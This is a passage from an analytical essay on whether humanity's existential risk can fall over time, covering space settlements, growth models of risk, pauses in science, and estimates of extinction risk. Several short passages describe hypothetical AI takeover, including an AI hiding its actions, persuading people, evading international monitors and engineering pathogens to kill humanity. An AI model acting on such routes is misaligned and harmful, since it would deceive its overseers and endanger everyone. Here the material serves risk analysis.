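Thorstad adds that settlements protect best against natural disasters, which make up very little of the danger. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then be unable to deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He accepts that the distances between stars might give settlements years to prepare for a disaster, but reaching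 enough stars would take many millennia. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting two millennia.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that humanity could survive the loss of most settlements as long as a few remained. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact with everyone else. A hostile AI that spread by radio would need somebody to receive it. Other settlements might give up modern technology. The political theorist Daniel Deudney fears that a settled solar system would be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that great distances give people fewer reasons to fight and give defenders time to prepare.

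Readers of Rendall's essay raised serious objections to relying on colonies on other planets for safety. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably send machines to the other planets too. People there would also need advanced technology just to breathe, so they couldn't take refuge in a simple farming life. One reader argued that more colonies would make the danger worse, because any one of them might invent something that destroys all the others. Another defended colonies, arguing that a colony could be useful without being permanently independent if it outlasted a disaster on Earth and then sent people back.

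How much settlements would help therefore depends on the kind of accident. They could save humanity from an escaped virus that killed everyone on Earth before it reached them, but not from vacuum collapse. No self-sufficient settlement exists yet, so they offer no protection.

### Running out of dangerous discoveries

The danger could also end if humanity eventually runs out of dangerous things to discover. Bostrom defines "technological maturity" as a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. If humanity survived to that point, few important first trials would remain, and transition risk would nearly disappear.

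State risk would remain, because a mature civilization would still know how to make every dangerous technology it had discovered, and its operators could still make mistakes. Bostrom himself warns that destruction might have the advantage over defence "even at technological maturity", which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

Humanity also has to survive until it reaches maturity. If two hundred dangerous steps remain and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 13%. Nobody knows how many steps remain, and if Nielsen is right that most possible technologies will never be discovered, maturity may be too far away to end the danger within a few centuries.

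### Wiser people and stronger institutions

Sagan hoped that humanity would become better at controlling what it invents, and used asteroids to explain why the order of events matters. Technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, through malice or technicians' carelessness. Yet without that technology, an impact will eventually destroy civilization. Sagan proposed waiting, because an impact large enough to threaten civilization happens on average perhaps once in 200,000 years. So people can take decades or centuries to build institutions they could trust with the power to move asteroids.

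Waiting is sensible in this case because the natural danger is so slow. Waiting is much harder when a rival may develop the technology first, or when other serious dangers continue in the meantime.

Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks humanity as a whole could become more patient even if individual people did not. Thorstad objects that Ord does not explain why this should happen or how it would quickly make the risk thousands of times smaller.

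Thorstad tests the idea on two of the virtues. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with every other country under one government, the people in charge would have twenty times as many people to protect, so preventing existential catastrophe would be at most twenty times as important to them. If the risk fell by the same factor, it would drop from 20% a century to 1%, which the table shows is still too high for a very long future. As for patience, some governments already have commissioners who represent future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

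But his limit of twenty applies to how much governments care, not to what they can achieve. A government that cared only slightly more might adopt a cheap measure that removed most of a particular risk. It is harder to answer Thorstad's point that nobody has described enough such measures to cover every danger.

### Bostrom's four options

Bostrom considers four things that could make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventing dangerous acts through policing, and establishing effective global governance.

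Restricting all technology would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom calls this unrealistic, and says the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow down particularly dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. Even a month's delay can matter if a new technology is dangerous only until a defence is ready, but delay is not a lasting solution if no adequate defence is possible.

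Changing enough people's motives would be extremely difficult. Where a technology lets individuals cause mass destruction, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to do so would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, since a single person might be enough. Accidents can happen without bad motives. Greater caution could prevent some accidents, but only if less cautious people did not soon start using the same technology.

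Preventive policing would have to be almost perfectly reliable. To show what that could involve, Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI software looks for suspicious activity. Officers watch anything the software flags, and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output in total.

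Even with policing, governments themselves may have reasons to do something dangerous. Global governance would solve this problem. A world authority could, for example, order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Without such an authority, governments during the Cold War achieved only limited disarmament, even though they understood the danger of nuclear annihilation.

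Both kinds of power would threaten liberty. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought someone might be listening would become more guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

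Building such a system after a threat appears might be too late, because people could start misusing a new discovery within hours or days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who seized control could use, and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

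These powers are better for preventing attacks than accidents. Inspectors could find a laboratory that was hiding its leaks, but neither policing nor a world government would do much more than a treaty to prevent a Type-0 disaster.

### Advanced AI as protection

*Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall's broader reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligent AI might gain a permanent advantage over all its competitors and neutralize the other existential risks, which would overcome the problem of background risk. *High risk, low reward* leaves this possibility aside because the questions about AI are too difficult to settle in a single paper. This is a large omission, because many pessimists consider AI one of the greatest dangers and it is also the most plausible way for the risk to fall quickly.

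Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has adapted Sagan's idea to AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes building AI as the "hardest and final challenge" for a civilization that has survived industrialization and nuclear weapons. He hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent later problems, but says this is "not guaranteed". He also warns that governments using AI against autocracies and terrorists could go too far and turn their own countries into surveillance states. He calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because others would build it anyway. His company sells AI, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

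AI cannot protect anyone from the danger of creating it. Developers would have to make the system safe before they could rely on it, and it would have to remain safe for as long as humanity depended on it. If it had a 1% chance of failing disastrously each century, humanity would face the same later risk as in the least hopeful column of the table. A system that reliably protected people could also make its owners' power permanent.

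### Is the risk really constant?

Rendall also objects to projecting a fixed risk far into the future. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that risk never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall finds much too pessimistic. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the yearly figure is at least ten times too high. If the risk were 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 37%.

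Some of the danger may also be transition risk rather than state risk, and some of the feared technologies may turn out to be impossible, in which case they will never cause a catastrophe. For these reasons Rendall puts the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said the figure was simply his subjective judgment.

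This criticism weakens the Simple Model more than the time-of-perils model, in which the risk does fall. The likelihood of such a fall remains in dispute. In a discussion with readers, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis could, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable.

A small chance of lasting safety can greatly lengthen humanity's expected future while barely improving its chance of surviving the next thousand years. Suppose the risk is 20% a century, with a 5% chance that it will drop to 0.01% after five centuries and a 95% chance that it will never drop. The 5% chance of safety raises the expected future from 4 centuries to about 168, because a few extremely long futures pull up the average. But it raises the chance of surviving the next ten centuries only from 11% to 12%.

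## The case that growth and technology bring safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that economic growth could lower the risk of catastrophe. In the December 2025 version, they argue that because some risky technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for more safety. By contrast, other economists had usually assumed that stopping technological development would be perfectly safe.

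### Less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version of their model, there is no safety policy and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A new level might be more dangerous than the last because people have learned to engineer viruses, or less dangerous because they have learned to detect them. To find the cumulative risk, multiply the hazard at each level by the time humanity spends there, and add up the results:

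cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard at level A, and (dA/dt)^(−1) is the time one unit of progress takes. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard at any level.

Suppose that humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.5% a year, after which the risk is negligible. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 78%. If humanity permanently stops developing technology during this stage, it has an 8% chance of surviving 500 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand.

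Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology would not help for long either. In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were set back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

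Faster progress can look like a mistake to the people living through it, because it can raise the risk in the short term while lowering the total risk. Suppose that 50 years with a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe are followed by 50 years at 0.5%, and that doubling the speed of progress halves the length of each stage. The chance of a catastrophe in the first 50 years is 5% at normal speed and 14% at double speed, because the dangerous stage begins sooner. But the chance of surviving both stages rises from 74% to 86%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down, even when concern for the long term is not.

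Stopping can be safer for a long time. If humanity in this example stopped for ever at a risk of 0.1% a year, it would be more likely to survive each of the next 300 years or so than if it went on at normal speed, but after that stopping would be worse. If it could stop at 0.01% a year, stopping would be better for about 3,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is about surviving for ever, so someone concerned with the next few centuries could reasonably reach a different one.

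The model also gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. If it never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, and faster growth may only make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that on this model alone, people who want to reduce the risk would have to speed up progress "on the blind hope" that the trend reverses.

### Technology that prevents errors

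Some inventions make errors rarer. Programmers normally test software on a sample of inputs, which may not include the one that makes it fail. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that the program behaves as intended for every input the proof covers, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. So far this has been too expensive for most software.

The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if AI makes it much easier to prove that code is correct, programmers will be able to verify far more software. A language model can write an invalid proof, but this does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

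Each proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. Such proofs could remove many of the faults that might cause a false alarm in a missile-warning system, but they would do little to prevent a Type-0 disaster, which results from a mistake about physics or biology.

### Why richer societies might pay for more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model shows how the risk could fall even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous. A now stands for the most that people could consume with the technology they have. They actually consume a share of it, x, and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for a system to detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

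δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α determines how quickly technology raises the risk, and β determines how strongly it responds to safety measures.

In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what people could consume and they keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and use everything extra for safety, the share they consume, x, halves, so x² falls to a quarter and the hazard is half what it was. The hazard falls only because β is greater than α. Otherwise, even giving up all the gains from growth would not reduce it, and people would have to cut their consumption towards zero. In the first version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

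An imaginary planner chooses x by comparing the well-being that people lose by consuming a little less with the benefit of a slightly lower risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and a catastrophe would destroy more because their lives are better. When people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Above a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

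Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is slightly too slow, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less well-being than the one before, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics. At that value, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

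Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with growth of 2% a year and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. In the simulation, the hazard rises until about 2049 and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of never having a man-made existential catastrophe. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Jumping ten years ahead along this path would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

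The planner also sacrifices a great deal of consumption. In the long run, possible consumption grows by 2% a year and actual consumption by only 0.8%. After a century at those rates, people would be consuming about 30% of what they could. By comparison, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and some of the spending against smaller disasters that also protects against larger ones.

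There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) notes that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These trends fit the theory, but they are only correlations. They also mostly concern dangers people have already seen, and often protection people buy for themselves, whereas existential accidents are unprecedented and protection against them is shared.

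### When speed itself is dangerous

The danger discussed so far is state risk. In 2016 the economist Charles Jones described transition risk with a "Russian roulette" model, in which each advance is like pulling the trigger once. Advancing faster leaves the total risk the same, and only stopping lowers it. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy in this model is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop.

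To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let transition risk vary with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If speed doubles, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ, but each stretch of progress takes half as long, so the risk of that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). In the roulette model, ζ is 1 and speed makes no difference. Going faster lowers the risk if ζ is less than 1 and raises it if ζ is greater than 1. The exponent may be greater than 1 because faster progress gives researchers less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

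The 2025 version puts more emphasis on the possibility of going too fast. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the safest growth rate can be finite if experiments are more dangerous when run close together, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". In their abstract, they call the safest rate "typically positive" and say it "may easily be high".

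The table gives a made-up example with a state risk of 0.1% a year and ζ equal to 2, so doubling the speed of a stretch of progress doubles its transition risk.

| Time taken | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 81% |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88% |
| 50 years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 25 years | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88% |
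| 10 years | 0.01 | 0.25 | 77% |

The safest pace in this example is fifty years. A society that took 200 years would become both safer and richer by speeding up, but one that took ten would have to choose between safety and wealth. Nobody has measured ζ for any real technology, so we cannot use the model to determine whether the world is moving faster or slower than the safest pace.

Good policy could make it safer to go fast. When experiments come close together, each moment is more dangerous, so the planner spends more on protection. With the values of β and γ from the earlier simulation, a brief speed-up after safety measures had begun would still lower the risk unless ζ was above 5. But this assumes one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its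 own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this part of their work as "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks whether the benefits of AI could justify an existential risk. According to a summary in Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, even infinite wealth might not be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers help explain why. Their assumption is that a year of life today is worth about four times what a person consumes in it. With γ at 1.5, unlimited consumption would make that year only 50% more valuable, so getting it would not be worth more than a one-in-three chance of death. Jones adds that people might accept more risk if AI could also help them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

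### Safety measures that do not keep up

Speeding up all technology equally is very different from speeding up only dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccine development while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce the risk more than changing the pace of research as a whole.

They also give a counterexample to their own argument, in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of technology. The hazard is A multiplied by x, and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2). If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5), the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of surviving for ever is 14%. If technology advances faster, so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5), the cumulative risk grows without limit, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

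Clancy describes a possible case in which a philanthropist pays to make scientific institutions work better, so biologists discover sooner how to make powerful new viruses. The best defence might come from AI, which companies develop mostly outside those institutions. The grants would then bring the danger forward but not the defence, and people would spend longer unprotected.

For the same reason, a delay can help if people use it to work on safety. Gan models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes developing stronger models. Because its total computing power keeps growing, it can later keep to its original development schedule with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 8% with a delay of at most a year. The result depends on how much a month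 of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on reasonably good policy. The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but must weigh the danger to everyone against the benefits of consumption. In a comment quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's first version treats safety as a single decision by all of humanity. He argued that rivalry leads countries to spend money on dangerous things however rich they become. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise warn that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling.

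Suppose the planner counts only a twentieth of what a catastrophe would destroy, because the rest of the loss falls on other countries. By a rough calculation with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula and the numbers from their simulation, safety measures would begin about a century later, and the hazard would then be more than ten times as high as under the best policy. The chance of surviving for ever would drop from 65% to a few percent.

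Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential safety even by conventional economic standards. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he objected that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first formula tied the risk to consumption, although technology itself probably causes the worst dangers. Their newer formula includes technology directly, which they believe answers his objection.

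Even where their argument holds, it is not a case against regulation. In their second model, growth lowers the risk largely because it brings forward the day "when regulation is severe". They favour measures against particular dangers if these do not slow the rest of the economy much.

### Would a pause in science save lives?

Clancy works out whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year. He assumes a new "time of perils" is coming, in which small groups can use engineered viruses to kill huge numbers of people. A pause would delay the start of this period by a year but also delay the benefits of science.

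Clancy illustrates the method with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. The child faces an extra chance of death, d, during the year that a pause would have made safe. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is d times the value of two lives. But a year of science also makes the grandchild richer and healthier. Clancy estimates that the extra income adds about 0.125% to the value of the grandchild's life, and better health adds another 0.261%. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if d is more than half the combined gain, or about 0.2%. In Clancy's preferred version of the full model, the threshold is 0.12%.

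For estimates of d, he turned to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organizers recruited 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events over short periods. The two groups still disagreed after debating the questions for dozens of hours. The typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, at some point before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The typical specialist put the chance at about 10%.

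Clancy converted the superforecasters' forecasts into an extra risk of death of about 0.002% a year, and the specialists' into about 0.04%. Both are well below the threshold. If engineered viruses could kill many people but not end civilization, continuing with science would be the better choice under either group's forecasts.

The possibility of extinction changes the answer, because the specialists put its yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. With the specialists' forecasts, slower science is better in one version of Clancy's model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. By simple proportion, the superforecasters' forecasts would raise that threshold to about 14,000 years. In Thorstad's Simple Model, humanity can expect another 400 years even at a risk of 20% a century, which is enough to justify slowing down on the specialists' forecasts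 but far too little on the superforecasters'.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, but the superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is also weak evidence that they can predict events that have never happened. His figures are of little direct use for judging the risk of accidents, since he is mainly concerned with bioterrorism.

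Clancy's pause helps because his basic calculation assumes that the danger, once it begins, does not end within the lifetimes that count, so starting a year later means one less year of danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, progress eventually brings safety if humanity can survive at all, so a pause delays the end of the danger as well as its beginning, and adds another year at today's risk. The tournament forecasts slightly support the idea that the danger will pass. They imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic falls after 2050, from 0.35% to 0.05% among the specialists and from 0.06% to 0.05% among the superforecasters. However, Clancy cautions that most such changes are much smaller than the spread of the forecasters' answers.

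## The case that an accident is unlikely to end humanity

Even if technology never becomes safe, an accident may never be bad enough to end humanity. People who hold this view accept that terrible accidents will happen, but doubt that one could kill everybody or leave the survivors unable to recover.

Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. *High risk, low reward* recounts that he thought the second would be many times worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants. It would also be much harder to bring about, since killing 99% of people today would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, notes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000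 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

### Why killing everyone is hard

ÓhÉigeartaigh calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once. A catastrophe would have to reach almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to do this before people found a response. Some communities depend much less than others on the systems that might break, so a long power cut that starved a city would do less harm to a village that grew its own food.

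One team of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. That would still leave about three billion people alive, and another team expects far less smoke. Vermeer's team imagined an AI launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, and concluded that some people would probably survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. But Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found that nuclear war could wipe out humanity before 2100.

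Natural disease has an even weaker record as a cause of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself.

Vermeer's team did find two ways an AI might cause human extinction, but both required deliberate planning. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to infect or kill the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get them made without international monitors noticing. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident".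 The argument is strong for viruses and chemicals, because nobody would be deliberately spreading an escaped virus to islands that had closed their harbours.

The argument that an accident is unlikely to end humanity is weaker for AI. Vermeer thinks an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity, namely the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. He accepts that developers might create such a system unintentionally. The accident would then be the creation of an AI that killed people deliberately. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that if people had permanently lost control, the AI would have billions of years to find the remaining survivors.

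A few other accidents would reach even isolated villagers, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They fear that such bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so the infection might not die out as ordinary epidemics do.

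### The steps between a disaster and extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the steps an argument for extinction has to explain. A hazard must first have serious effects in the real world. Those effects must spread widely, efforts to stop them must fail, and the damage must become a catastrophe for civilization. Finally, the survivors must fail to preserve what they need or to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that a failure can spread isn't enough to show that humanity could never recover from it.

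The same reasoning applies to accidents without AI. For a virus that infects a laboratory worker to end humanity, it must:

1. infect people outside the laboratory
2. spread around the world
3. defeat quarantines, treatments and vaccines
4. bring down the services that keep societies alive
5. leave no group able to survive and rebuild

If the chance of passing each of the five steps were one in ten, a made-up figure, the chance of passing all five would be 1 in 100,000. This is why sceptics find it misleading to count every laboratory leak as a narrow escape from extinction.

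The odds at each step depend on what has already gone wrong. A pandemic severe enough to defeat every treatment would also keep engineers, farmers and police at home. If that raised the chance of each of the last two steps from one in ten to one in two, the chance of passing all five would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency crews, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure.

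For a disaster that does pass through civilization-wide catastrophe, the paper reduces the calculation to

chance of existential catastrophe = P × (1 − Q)

where P is the chance of the civilization-wide catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent loss. If P is 10% and Q is 95%, the result is 0.5%. Sceptics can therefore accept an alarming value of P as long as Q is high. A few accidents, such as one that destroyed the planet at once, would have a Q of zero.

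### Learning from smaller accidents

Resilience is also a strategy for dealing with danger, and the classic case for it is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts that the book opens with two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". In the second, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them. Wildavsky argued that resilience, meaning learning from errors and recovering in better shape, is usually the better strategy. His reasons were that nobody can predict most dangers, and that people who avoid all small failures get no practice in coping with large ones.

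Learning from accidents works well when small accidents come before large ones. Suppose that accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. The first accident to kill at least a thousand people then has only a 1% chance of killing 100,000 or more. People would usually see many smaller accidents of the same kind before a huge one, and could change their methods. This does not help with technologies that produce no small failures first.

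Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. He denied that the accident had refuted his case for taking risks and wrote that accidents show that risk is part of life. That is a reasonable answer for a reactor accident that most of the world could watch and learn from.

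Wildavsky's argument for resilience is a good reason to tolerate many ordinary accidents, but not an existential one. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a world so precarious that the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, where people would have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky also accepted in his later book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

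According to a review from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, one of his examples is how well the human body overcomes infections. But the immune system became so good because, over millions of years, individuals with weaker defences died and others survived to have children. Humanity can't improve its defences this way, because there is no other humanity to survive if ours dies out.

### What is known about recovery

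No global industrial civilization has ever collapsed, so the evidence on recovery is indirect. Many earlier societies fell and others later rose in the same places, but the new societies could use crops, tools and knowledge that neighbours had kept. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbours. They would have libraries and plenty of refined metal, but less easily mined fuel.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans after 1492 killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The indigenous peoples did not die out, and many millions of their descendants are alive today. But the survivors did not regain control of their future, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned, because invaders took over while the epidemics were still spreading.

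*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In its model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and then starts again with part of the original stock. In one scenario, the stock is 600 units and people use 2.5 a year, so the first collapse comes after 240 years. Each recovery takes 100 years and restores only a tenth of the stock, which lasts another 24 years. The civilization is active for 384 of the 1,000 years. If each recovery restored half the stock instead, the civilization would be active for 600 years.

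Across the scenarios, the active share ranged from about 38% to 100%, depending mostly on how quickly people used resources and how much of the stock a recovery restored. But Blanco and colleagues chose these two values to fit imagined societies rather than measuring them. The simulated civilization always restarts after a fixed delay, so the simulation cannot show whether a real one would restart.

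*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a failure to recover from a collapse by some date would not prove that recovery is impossible. Survivors could also recover without restoring today's institutions or technology. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be existential has to explain what would permanently prevent survivors from rebuilding, and sceptics have to explain how survivors would rebuild.

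### Forecasts of nuclear doom

Sceptics can also point out that eminent people have wrongly predicted disaster. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear weapons were certain to explode within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. In 1979 Lord Mountbatten, a former head of Britain's armed forces, said that the world stood on the brink of the final abyss.

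None of this has happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. The magazine UnHerd offered ten reasons why Russell's prediction failed, some of them jokes. The serious ones include that the threat of retaliation made war unattractive and that most countries did not think an arsenal was worth the trouble. The last is luck, as when a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a false report of an American attack in 1983.

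Snow's failed prediction shows that his estimate was far too high. For an explosion to be 99% likely within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 37%. Even at 10% a year, the world would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting from 1945 to today without one. The smallest accident of this kind would have killed few people and left many to report it, so a lack of survivors can't by itself explain why none is on record.

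The same record is much less useful for distinguishing between the smaller risks that matter over centuries. If someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, then after 81 years without an explosion they should still give 1% about a one-in-three chance, because even at that rate the world had a 44% chance of getting this far.

Russell's forecast is harder to judge because it allowed for surprises. A warning can also help to prevent what it predicts, and Russell spent much of the next decade campaigning against nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how much difference this made. Failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts certain doom by a given date, but they are only weak evidence against a forecast of a 1% risk per century.

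### Estimates of the total risk

Most published estimates of existential risk are well below certainty. Toby Ord estimated the total risk at one in six after judging each hazard separately. He gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, engineered pandemics one in thirty and nuclear war one in a thousand. He says he intends these numbers to show "the right order of magnitude". ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them.

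A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom produced a figure close to Ord's. Participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with most of the risk coming from emerging or future technology. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates are subjective and people who attend such a conference are unusually likely to take the danger seriously.

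The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy used for his pandemic forecasts, was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

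The superforecasters also think extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

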